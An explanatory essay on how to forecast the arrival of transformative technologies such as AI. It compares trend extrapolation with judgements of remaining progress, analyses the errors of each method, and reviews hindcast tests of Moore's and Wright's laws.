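# Forecasting when transformative technologies arrive: extrapolating trends versus judging how much progress remains

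## The two methods and how each produces a date

Forecasters commonly use one of two methods to estimate when a technology that does not exist yet will arrive. Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements of performance, cost or input and extends it until it reaches a required level. For example, an engineer might plot battery prices and read off the year in which electric cars become cheap. Remaining-progress judgement starts with a person's estimate of how much of the needed progress has already been made, and infers from that how long the rest will take. For example, an engineer might judge that the field has solved most of the hard problems, so the rest should take ten more years.

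The dates matter most when the technology is transformative. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) start from what economists call a general purpose technology, such as electricity or the steam engine, which has much room for improvement at first and eventually spreads widely, finds many uses and has many spillover effects. On their account, a change is transformative if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. They distinguish three levels: nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy without finding broad economic use, electricity transformed much of daily life, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions changed the nature of civilisation. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open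 Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) reserves the term "transformative AI" for the highest level, a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Human-level AI, which does nearly all cognitive tasks as well as people, would probably qualify, but so might a system that lacked many human abilities and was extremely good at science.

Next year's price of a product already on sale is far easier to forecast. It has an agreed unit and a long record, and anyone can check the forecast in a year. Errors in the assumed growth rate also have little effect over so short a period. If a quantity grows by 35% a year and the forecaster assumed 30%, the forecast is off by 4% after one year and by a factor of three after thirty. For a transformative technology, forecasters must look much further ahead with no past arrivals of that technology to learn from, and people disagree about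 what would count as one. Karnofsky named long timelines, vague concepts and a lack of detailed public analysis as typical of developments that are nearly impossible to forecast, but he still put at least a 10% chance on transformative AI within twenty years. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was willing to sketch how existing AI would evolve over a decade, but thought the breakthroughs leading to general-purpose AI were much harder to predict.

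### Trend extrapolation

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 studies, describes extrapolation as fitting the line or curve that best matches the historical data, then continuing it into the future. These two steps are enough to forecast a value, such as a price in 2035. Forecasting when a technology will arrive takes two more steps, choosing the level that counts as arrival and finding when the curve reaches it.

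The forecaster first chooses a measure that has a past record and some bearing on the technology. The next step is to fit a growth rate. If the quantity grows by a constant percentage each year, its logarithm plotted against time is a straight line, and the slope of that line gives the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. Then the forecaster chooses the finish line, the level at which the technology counts as having arrived, and solves for the date:

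wait = doubling time × log₂(finish line ÷ present level)

The logarithm to base 2 is the number of doublings still to come. A target eight times the present level is three doublings away, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If each doubling takes two years, reaching the target takes six years.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, currently extrapolates a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, that a system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) sets the finish line at a month of work, or 167 hours, and extrapolates to a date between late 2028 and early 2031. According to the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the best measured model at the start of 2026 had a time horizon of about five hours, which is 5.1 doublings short of 167. METR (2026) fitted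 a doubling time of about 196 days to its whole record and about 131 days to the years since 2023. Depending on which period is used, the remaining doublings would take 2.7 or 1.8 years.

The forecast date depends on the choice of curve as well as the choice of years. Tsai and colleagues note that success depends on picking a suitable curve. An exponential curve eventually reaches the required level, whereas a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling, may never reach it.

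Even a large error in the target level changes the formula's date fairly little when doublings are fast. Setting the target ten times too low makes the date 3.3 doublings too early, which is a little over three years for something that doubles yearly but 33 years for something that doubles once a decade.

### Remaining-progress judgement

Judgements of remaining progress come as a percentage, as a list of missing components, or as a bare statement that the goal is near.

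The percentage is the only form with a formula of its own. Suppose a field has covered a share f of the distance from some starting point to the finish line, and took n years to do so. At the same average pace the whole journey takes n/f years, of which n have already gone:

wait = n/f − n = n(1−f)/f

The economist Robin Hanson used this method in *AI Progress Estimate*. He and the researchers he informally asked guessed that AI had come 5 to 10% of the way to human abilities in twenty years. At that rate, the rest would take another 380 years if the figure is 5%, or 180 years if it is 10%. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* states the underlying assumption that AI will keep progressing at the average rate observed so far.

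Both n and f have to refer to the same starting point, and a percentage quoted alone usually lacks one. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities, worth 10% each, with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Estimating a date requires both scores, because 57% alone doesn't give a rate of progress. The models came out about 2.4 years apart, and the score rose 30 points in that time. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take another 3.4 years, until around the start of 2029.

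That sum also depends on how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets a high score in one ability hide the complete absence of another. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, so a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together, would have made its total zero too. The "share covered" therefore depends on someone's judgement about how to weight and combine the scores, as well as on the test results.

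A list of missing components gives more detail about what remains but less about how long it will take. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points by the size of advance each needs: ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, or a paradigm shift that reshapes the field. They conclude that ordinary engineering will probably deliver everything except long-term memory storage, which needs one standard breakthrough. Khoja then gives a 50% chance that a company releases a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

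The essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Continual learning is much the same as Khoja and Hiscott's memory item. Yet the essay concludes from its list that AGI is far away, because each item is basic science and nobody knows how long basic science takes. The disagreement is more about how many years to allow for each item than about which items are missing, and neither list settles that. Russell, in getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, agreed that several breakthroughs stood between AI and human level, but added that breakthroughs can happen overnight. His example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy on 11 September 1933, the day before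 Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

Lists of remaining problems may also be too short. Karnofsky's advisers drew up a list of "core open problems" in AI, but he thought it highly possible that there were many more they had not thought of. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* raises a similar worry, finding it odd that Hassabis could name several missing capabilities, seem unsure that he had them all, and still expect AGI in three to five years.

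Some judgments of how much progress remains give neither the share of the work completed nor a list of the steps left. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us". This may well be true, but the wait could still be two years or twenty, because a step's likelihood doesn't determine how long it takes. An unlikely step can be quick once someone finds it, and building power stations can be slow even though it is not conceptually difficult. To get a date from a statement like this, readers have to assume a rate of progress.

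### One example through both

Take a quantity that doubles every year. It began at 1, has reached about 1,000 after ten years, and must reach 1,000,000.

Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 takes almost exactly ten doublings. At one doubling a year, the extrapolator forecasts a wait of ten years.

A person judging remaining progress has to decide what fraction of the way to 1,000,000 a level of 1,000 represents, and for the same technology the answer depends on the scale. On a linear scale, where every unit counts equally, 1,000 is 0.1% of 1,000,000. With n = 10 and f = 0.001, the share formula gives about 10,000 years. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, ten of the twenty doublings are complete, so f = 0.5 and the formula gives ten years.

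| Years elapsed | Level | Share covered, linear scale | Share covered, logarithmic scale | Wait from the share formula on a linear scale | True wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.003% | 25% | about 160,000 years | 15 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 50% | about 10,000 years | 10 years |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.3% | 75% | about 440 years | 5 years |
| 19 | 524,288 | 52% | 95% | about 17 years | 1 year |

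On the linear scale, almost all of the progress happens in the last few years, and the forecast of the time remaining is still far too long one year before the end.

The extrapolator and the logarithmic judge both arrive at ten years because, for steady exponential growth, their methods are the same calculation when the judge counts progress in doublings. If the starting level is S, the present level P, the finish line F and the doubling time T, then the years elapsed are n = T × log₂(P/S), and the share covered on a logarithmic scale is f = log₂(P/S) ÷ log₂(F/S). When both are substituted into the judge's formula, n(1−f)/f, the terms in S cancel, leaving T × log₂(F/P), which is the extrapolation formula.

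People who say that a field is "10% of the way there" seldom mention which scale they mean, and quite possibly have not chosen one. The right scale is the one on which the technology advances at a steady rate. A wall that the same crew lays brick by brick advances steadily on a linear scale, so if half is built after a week, the rest will take another week. The futurist Ray Kurzweil often cites the Human Genome Project as a case where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale instead. In his account, as Fortune reports it, the project was meant to take 15 years, was 1% finished after seven, and seemed impossible to critics. On a linear scale, the share formula would have given it 693 more years. If progress doubled every year, 1% would grow to 128% in seven years, which is enough to finish within the planned 15.

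### What each method takes from the other

Extrapolating a trend produces a date only if the forecaster also decides what level of capability is enough, such as AI that can complete a month-long task or a computer as powerful as a brain. That decision is a judgement about how much progress the technology needs. The biological-anchors approach to AI involves both steps. As Epoch AI summarises it, the forecaster chooses an estimate of the computation that nature needed to produce general intelligence, and extrapolates economic trends to find when a comparable training run becomes feasible.

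More elaborate models contain more such decisions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates towards milestones such as the full automation of coding. Its forecast for that milestone was about three to five years later than the group's previous one, largely because the modellers now expected AI to speed up AI research less along the way. One input describes whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that this input alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049, and suggests that the time horizon may be too poorly defined to determine the input's value. Such a forecast depends a good deal on judgement as well as on a measured trend.

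Forecasters who judge how much progress remains rely in turn on extrapolation. If they express progress as a percentage, they assume that the past average rate will continue. If they list the problems that remain, they assume a time for each, usually by comparing it with how quickly the field solved earlier problems, which is an informal extrapolation from unrecorded data.

Both methods differ from asking experts for a date. A direct survey asks for the year by which the respondent sees, say, a 50% chance of human-level AI, and the respondent may base the answer on a trend, a feeling about remaining progress, or very little. Karnofsky suspected that most answers were off the cuff. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records Hanson's complaint that the answers change with the wording, for instance when the question becomes when most people will lose their jobs. The share question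 at least asks researchers about progress they have seen in their own field during their careers, and someone else then calculates the date. AI Impacts found that a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers gave the same median, 2056, from a direct question and from the shares they reported, though other direct wordings gave less consistent results.

### What a good record would mean

The simplest score for a dated forecast is its error in years, the forecast date minus the actual date. The sign of the error shows whether the forecast was too early or too late. Someone who forecasts one technology ten years too early and another ten years too late is off by ten years on average but has no overall bias, while someone who is ten years too early both times is off by the same average amount and is clearly biased towards optimism. If the forecast date has passed and the technology has still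 not arrived, we know only that the error is at least the number of years since that date. Leaving out such cases makes people who forecast too early look more accurate than they were.

Probabilities need other measures, such as calibration and the Brier score. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen; in the example from Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms*, predictions made with 30% confidence should come true about 30% of the time. Establishing calibration takes many forecasts, and a forecaster who gives the long-run average every time can be well calibrated but nearly useless. The Brier score also reflects how well a forecaster distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average, over all the yes-or-no questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not).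 Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25. If a model first passed Khoja's threshold in 2029, his 50% for the end of 2028 would score 0.25 and his 80% for the end of 2030 would score 0.04, an average of 0.145. Altman's statement can't be given a Brier score because it contains no probability or deadline.

A forecast of a measured quantity is much easier to check than a forecast of an arrival. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* appeared a month after its author's predictions for AI's software skills, which already looked much too low. People can dispute whether a technology has arrived even when the evidence is available. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition, and that the systems tested in 2025 fail the one based on human ability tests because it requires parity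 across the full range of abilities.

Sometimes a technology's arrival corresponds to a point on the scale being extrapolated. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues recall that Russell and Peter Norvig, in a 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and correctly predicted that a machine would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov had a rating on the same scale, so Russell and Norvig did not have to guess what rating a program would need. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that no comparable metric existed for progress towards human-level machine intelligence.

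In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. He got this date by extrapolating the growth of computing power to his estimate of the human brain's computing power. According to the page *Moore's Law*, which reproduces a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, computing power reached his 2010 level two years early, but human-level AI did not arrive with it. His extrapolation and his arrival date should be scored separately, because a single score would hide how much better the extrapolation was.

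## What theory says about the errors of each method

Extrapolation uses the logarithm of the target level, which reduces the effect of a mistake about the target, but a mistake about the doubling time changes the predicted wait by the same proportion. The share formula, n(1−f)/f, divides by the share f, so when f is small, a slight error in it can move the predicted date by centuries.

### Errors in an extrapolated date

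If the true threshold for a technology's arrival is k times the assumed one, the arrival date shifts by log₂ k doubling times, however long the forecast wait. A factor of ten adds 3.3 doubling times and a factor of a hundred adds 6.6. An error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally. If doublings take 50% longer than assumed, a wait of four years becomes six and a wait of forty becomes sixty.

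Whether an error in the threshold or in the doubling time matters more depends on how much progress remains. If a forecaster estimates that three doublings remain but has set the threshold ten times too low, the estimate omits about 3.3 doublings, more than half of the true wait. A 50% error in the doubling time would add only the equivalent of one and a half doublings. When the estimate is more than about seven doublings, the error in the doubling time is larger.

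AI Futures Project revised both inputs in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, cut his estimate of the doubling time for AI's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one. In the simple formula, the lower finish line removes 1.6 doublings, or about nine months at the old rate, and the faster doublings take 27% off whatever wait remains. If ten doublings had been left, the two changes together would have cut the wait from 55 months to 34. (The group's own model is more complicated, because it lets doublings speed up.)

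Growth rates also mattered most when *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* put tournament forecasters' estimates into an Epoch AI model. Yearly growth in spending explained more of the difference in results than any other input, closely followed by the growth rate of algorithmic progress.

### Errors in a judgement of what remains

The table shows the wait if a field has worked for 20 years, and how the wait changes if the judge's estimate of the share is off by five percentage points.

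| Share judged covered | Wait | Wait if the true share is 5 points lower | Wait if it is 5 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 years | no progress yet, so no date | 180 years |
| 10% | 180 years | 380 years | 113 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 24 years | 16 years |
| 80% | 5 years | 6.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 90% | 2.2 years | 3.5 years | 1.1 years |

At the top of the table, one percentage point changes the forecast a great deal. Raising the share from 5% to 6% brings the date forward by 67 years, whereas raising it from 50% to 51% brings it forward by about nine months. It is hard to believe that anyone can tell 5% of the way to human-level AI from 6%. Near the end, errors are small in years but large in proportion. Someone who says 90% when the truth is 95% will forecast a wait about twice as long as they should.

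The forecast also depends on whether we average people's answers or the waits those answers imply. If one researcher says 5% and another says 15%, their average answer of 10% implies a wait of 180 years, but the average of the two implied waits is 247 years. AI Impacts reports medians, which largely avoids this problem.

All these figures assume a constant pace, and that assumption can matter more than the share covered. Suppose again that a field has covered 10% in 20 years. If its progress grows with the square of the time spent, it needs 20 ÷ √0.1, or 63 years in total, so 43 remain. If its progress grows with the square root of the time spent, it needs 20 ÷ 0.1², or 2,000 years in total, so 1,980 remain. If it had covered 90% in 20 years, 1.1 and 4.7 years would remain, respectively.

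A list of missing components can be too long as well as too short. If it treats every item as indispensable, the forecast date will be too late, because engineers can often work around an obstacle. The essay *Technology Forecasting* describes this mistake as treating a technology as conjunctive (requiring every step) when it is disjunctive (requiring only one route to work). The Manhattan Project, for instance, pursued several ways of producing bomb material in parallel because each looked doubtful. Suppose a technology requires solving six problems, and each independently has an 80% chance of being solved within ten years. The probability that all six are solved by then is 26%. If each problem has two independent routes to a solution, each with an 80% chance, the probability is 78%.

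### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Extrapolation has its own problem of shape, since growth that looks exponential may be the start of a logistic curve. A logistic curve follows the equation

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

where y is the present level, y′ is its rate of increase, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is far below L, the bracket is almost exactly 1, which leaves y′ = ky, the equation of exponential growth. The ceiling has dropped out.

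A quantity that would grow by 35% a year without any limit grows by about 34.65% if its ceiling is 100 times the present level, and by about 34.97% if the ceiling is 1,000 times the present level. To tell these ceilings apart, a forecaster would have to measure growth to within a third of a percentage point, and few records of technology are that precise.

Better measurements would not necessarily show where the ceiling is. Three perfect data points are enough to fix a curve known to be logistic, but Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, point out that the underlying process may not be logistic. They construct S-shaped curves that are purely exponential up to half the ceiling. Below that level, even infinitely many perfect measurements fit every ceiling equally well. Early adoption figures for a new product can pose a similar problem, because they come from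 enthusiasts and may be no guide to how everyone else will behave. Fitting a logistic curve to such data still produces a definite ceiling, but only because the shape of the curve was assumed.

The fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Sandberg and colleagues find that early fits put the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at around twice the current level. The review *Forecasting* (2020) says that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that forecasters should favour the fit with the highest ceiling. In the standard example, the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production went on rising. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason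 to think growth meets strong resistance from the start.

Data from late in a logistic curve locate its ceiling far more precisely than earlier data do. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic curve to the oil that the United States has extracted by traditional methods. The data cover 85% of the curve, and the fit locates the ceiling to within 2.8%, at 95% confidence. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) uses data from only the early and middle stages of a logistic curve and obtains an extremely wide range for the ceiling. By the time forecasters can estimate the ceiling precisely, most of the growth they wanted to predict has already happened.

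An undetected ceiling doesn't always spoil the date, however. If growth is logistic and the present level is far below the ceiling L, solving the equation for the time to reach a finish line F gives the exponential answer plus a delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(L ÷ (L − F))

The delay is 0.15 of a doubling if the finish line is at a tenth of the ceiling, one doubling if it is at half, and 3.3 doublings if it is at 90%. A tenfold error in the finish line also shifts the forecast by 3.3 doublings. If the finish line is at or above the ceiling, the technology never arrives. The extrapolator therefore only needs to know whether the ceiling is well above the finish line, which is much easier to judge than the ceiling's exact level.

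The slogan that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve is true, but it doesn't tell a forecaster when the curve will bend. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander collects forecasts that put the bend at about the time they were made, including United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to level off and a logistic fit to AI task lengths that the next model released soon exceeded.

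A trend may continue after one technology reaches its limit. *Technology Forecasting* notes that an exponential trend can be a stack of S-curves, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and computers kept improving. A sound argument that the current technology is nearly exhausted therefore doesn't settle whether another will replace it. Sometimes none does, as in Alexander's example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one.

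### How long a trend is likely to last

If a forecaster doesn't understand what drives a trend, its age may be the only evidence about its future. The Lindy rule is that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted. Alexander applies the rule to AI as a default for people who distrust detailed models. He counts the era of rapid scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. He therefore expects it to last about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

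The 22% comes from assuming that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. Under that assumption, something that has lasted a years has a probability of a/(a+d) of lasting at least another d, so

probability of ending within d years = d/(a+d)

With a = 7 and d = 2, the chance of ending within two years is 2/9, or 22%. Setting d equal to a gives one half, so the median is seven more years. Alexander writes "on average", but the mean of this distribution is infinite because the small chances of extremely long lives add to it without limit. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, describes another version, with an exponent of 2, in which the mean remaining life equals the age. In that version the chance of ending within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median is only 2.9 more years. "About as long again" therefore describes the median in the first version and the mean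 in the second.

Ord also explains where an exponent of 1 might come from. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, and the forecaster doesn't know that chance but considers every value from zero to some maximum equally likely. Each year the trend survives is evidence against the higher values, so the longer it lasts, the closer the forecaster's probabilities get to the formula above, even though the trend's actual chance of ending stays the same. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, reach the same formula by modifying an older rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened before.

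The rule has passed some undemanding tests. In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott used a version of it to give 95% ranges for the remaining life of 44 Broadway plays. Ord reports that all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within their ranges. But the ranges ran from one thirty-ninth of a play's present age to thirty-nine times it, and the physicist Caves (2000) objects in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that almost any range that wide would succeed. The rule fails in a harder case that Caves offers. It gives a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150, because it leaves out what we know about how long people live. Caves concludes that the rule is justified only when we know nothing that sets a time scale.

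AI companies can build data centres only so fast, and their spending cannot outgrow the economy for ever. Alexander prefers a forecast based on such facts when one is available, and he admits he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

The answer also depends on when the forecaster says the trend began. One who starts in 2017, the year Alexander gives for OpenAI's first GPT model, gets an 18% chance that the trend will end within two years. One who counts only the faster growth that METR has measured since 2023 gets 40%. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* lists the choice of start date as a weakness of such rules, but considers it more serious that they ignore what people knew at the outset and so usually exaggerate the chance of something unprecedented.

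Forecasters must also choose the unit in which to measure a trend's age. In estimating when AGI might arrive, Open Philanthropy counted the attempts made so far in three alternative units: years, researcher-years and computation. If an input doubles every year, the next two years will use three times as much of it as all previous years combined. A trend then has a 75% chance of ending within two years if its age is measured in that input, compared with 22% if its age is measured in calendar years.

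The rule is still useful as a rough correction. If METR's trend continues, it will reach month-long tasks 1.8 to 2.7 years after the start of 2026. By the calendar version of the rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 20 to 28% chance of changing before then. The rule doesn't distinguish between a slowdown and an acceleration.

### The argument from computing power

The researchers Mark Xu and Carl Shulman have made the best-developed theoretical case against extrapolating estimated shares of progress in a straight line. They dispute the figure of 372 more years from 2020, which AI Impacts derived from Hanson's informal survey of AI experts.

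1. To extend past progress at its average rate is to assume that the conditions behind it continue.
2. Those conditions included enormous growth in computation. In the twenty years the experts were judging, the computation available for AI research grew roughly a thousandfold.
3. If the price of computation keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years, 372 years make it 10⁴⁸ times cheaper. If the world economy keeps growing by 3.5% a year, spending on the largest training run rises about 10⁵ times. Together, that is about 10⁵³ times more computation.
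4. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, so the forecast has human-level AI arriving when a training run can use 10⁷⁶.
5. That vastly exceeds the computation in the evolutionary process that produced human intelligence. Since evolution succeeded with far less, human-level AI cannot require that much.

Xu and Shulman conclude that judged progress must speed up as inputs grow, with the last few tenfold increases adding much more than the first few. They compare this with evolution, where chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time had passed, though most people would probably rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90% of the way to human level.

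The fifth step assumes that a lack of computation is what holds AI back. One could reply that nobody would know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited computation. The figure of 10⁵³ would then be a by-product of waiting for ideas, and its absurd size would not be evidence of how long the ideas will take. The third step is also questionable, because Xu and Shulman acknowledge that their price trend runs past physical limits. If computation stops getting cheaper long before 2392, the past rate of progress may not last either, and the wait could be longer than the straight line implies.

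Hanson cannot easily use the first reply, because he thinks that hardware drives much of the progress in ideas. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, he notes that algorithms have improved about as fast as the machines they run on. On one production-planning problem, software became 43 million times faster in 15 years, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from processors and about 43,000 from algorithms. He thinks this happens because good ideas for algorithms are plentiful, but researchers cannot explore most of them until hardware improves. If he is right, algorithms will slow down when hardware does, and centuries of steady progress would need centuries of growing computation. Hanson therefore has to accept either an enormous computing requirement or faster progress.

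The argument is much weaker against shorter forecasts. AI Impacts derived a wait of 142 years from the answers of more experienced researchers in a later survey. For that wait, the same calculation gives about 10⁴³ operations, which Xu and Shulman call extremely high but arguable. For waits of three or four decades, they mainly object that spending cannot keep growing so fast.

### Why the last part may be slow

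One reason to expect the opposite of what Xu and Shulman predict is that people tend to solve easy problems first, leaving the hardest for the end.

According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the economist Chad Jones estimated from a century of data that the share of tasks not yet automated shrinks by about 2% a year. At that rate, automating half of all tasks takes 34 years, 90% takes 114 years and 99% takes 228. A forecaster who saw 90% of tasks automated after 114 years and assumed a steady pace would expect to finish in 13 more years, when even reaching 99% would take another 114.

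Unfinished tasks can matter a great deal even when few remain. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, model production as a set of tasks in which the weak links limit total output, so an economy can automate most tasks and still grow slowly. Bayesian Investor replies that AI has already altered the long-term trend, and that the bottleneck disappears once general-purpose robots can do the remaining tasks. For human-level AI, how long the last tasks take depends partly on the definition, since "nearly all" tasks could mean 90% of them or 99%.

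Inputs can grow faster while the remaining problems get harder. In *Lognormal Jobs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson supposes that each job needs a certain amount of computing power before a machine can do it, and that these amounts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Exponential growth in computing then moves along the bell curve at a constant speed. Hanson infers that machines would displace workers at a roughly steady rate. A writer on Econlib (2011) replied to a similar argument of Hanson's by noting that a long S-curve can look like a straight line for a long time near the bottom.

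Hanson's bell curve produces an S-curve, so a judge of remaining progress who extends the past pace in a straight line would be far too pessimistic early on and too optimistic near the end. If the share of jobs that machines can do rises from 1% to 10% in 20 years and computing grows steadily, the share takes another 49 years to reach 90% and 20 more to reach 99%. A judge at 10% who extends the pace of the first 20 years expects to wait about 200 years for 99%, when the true wait is 69. A judge at 90% who extends the average pace since 1% expects to wait seven years, when the true wait is 20.

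We need evidence to know whether real technologies behave like this and how large forecasters' errors are. The accuracy of extrapolation depends on how often trends bend before the technology arrives and how much their growth rates drift. The accuracy of judgments about remaining progress depends largely on which scale the forecaster has in mind. We can estimate some of these quantities from past technologies and old forecasts.

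## Statistical tests of extrapolation on past technologies

Researchers can use hindcasts to find out how often trends bend and how much their growth rates drift. In a hindcast, a researcher fits a trend using only the data up to some past year, extends it, and compares the forecast with what followed. A single price record provides many such tests, because almost every year in it can be the starting point for forecasts of every later year.

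### Moore's law and Wright's law

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used hindcasts to compare six formulas for how costs fall, two of which are well known. They tested the formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, solar panels and beer, each with 10 to 39 years of unbroken yearly figures for production and inflation-adjusted cost.

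Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the general version of Moore's law, the cost of any technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = B × e^(−mt)

Here t is time in years, and B and m are constants that the forecaster fits to each technology. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, relates cost to cumulative production x, the total number of units ever made:

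cost = B × x^(−w)

Under this law, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio of actual to forecast cost, and found that the square root of this error grew by about 0.025 a year under every formula. A typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

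One formula, from the economist William Nordhaus, combined time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A close fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a curve will forecast well, which is a good reason to run hindcasts.

Moore's and Wright's laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a rate g, Wright's law implies that cost falls at a constant rate m = w × g, as in Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential growth in production for almost every technology, and the fitted values of w were close to m/g, as this argument predicts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's. When one law forecast too much progress,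 the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

The comparison somewhat favors Wright's law, because the law forecasts cost at a given level of production. Someone who wants a date has to forecast production as well. *From Sputnik to Starship*, which applies Wright's law to space launches, assumes that the payload sent to orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year, its average from 2010 to 2025. On that assumption, the cost of launching a kilogram falls from about $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 in 2040. The paper starts the average in 2010 because costs seem to have fallen faster with experience since then. The rate of improvement can therefore change even for a technology that follows Wright's law closely.

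Nagy and colleagues also used Moore's law to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels, with data up to 2009. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These ranges show the expected error, so they are narrower than 95% ranges. Coal power cost roughly 5 cents at the time. On these figures, solar electricity would reach 5 cents in about 2022, but a twofold error in the cost would move that date by about six years.

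### How forecast errors grow

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a formula for how wide the range around a forecast should be and tested it on many technologies at once.

They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change in log cost, which is negative when costs fall. The shock is random, with standard deviation K. Conventional regression treats a shock as a temporary departure from the trend, but in a random walk its effect is permanent because later changes start from the new level. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest log cost and adds μ for each year ahead. To estimate μ, they subtract the first recorded log cost from the last and divide by the number of years between them.

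This forecast can go wrong in two ways: new shocks accumulate, and the estimate of μ may be off. If the record contains m yearly changes and the forecast looks τ years ahead, then

expected squared error = K² × (m−1)/(m−3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks, which add K² to the squared error each year. The τ²/m comes from error in estimating the drift. Estimating μ from m changes gives a squared error of K²/m, and because the forecast repeats the same error every year for τ years, this squared error is multiplied by τ². The fraction (m−1)/(m−3) accounts for having to estimate K as well, and is close to 1 unless the record is very short.

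The two terms in the bracket are equal when τ = m. When a forecast looks further ahead than the record reaches back, uncertainty about the trend therefore adds more to the expected squared error than future shocks do. For a forecast ten years ahead, the formula gives an expected squared error of 60K² with five yearly changes and about 14K² with 33, so the longer record roughly halves the typical error.

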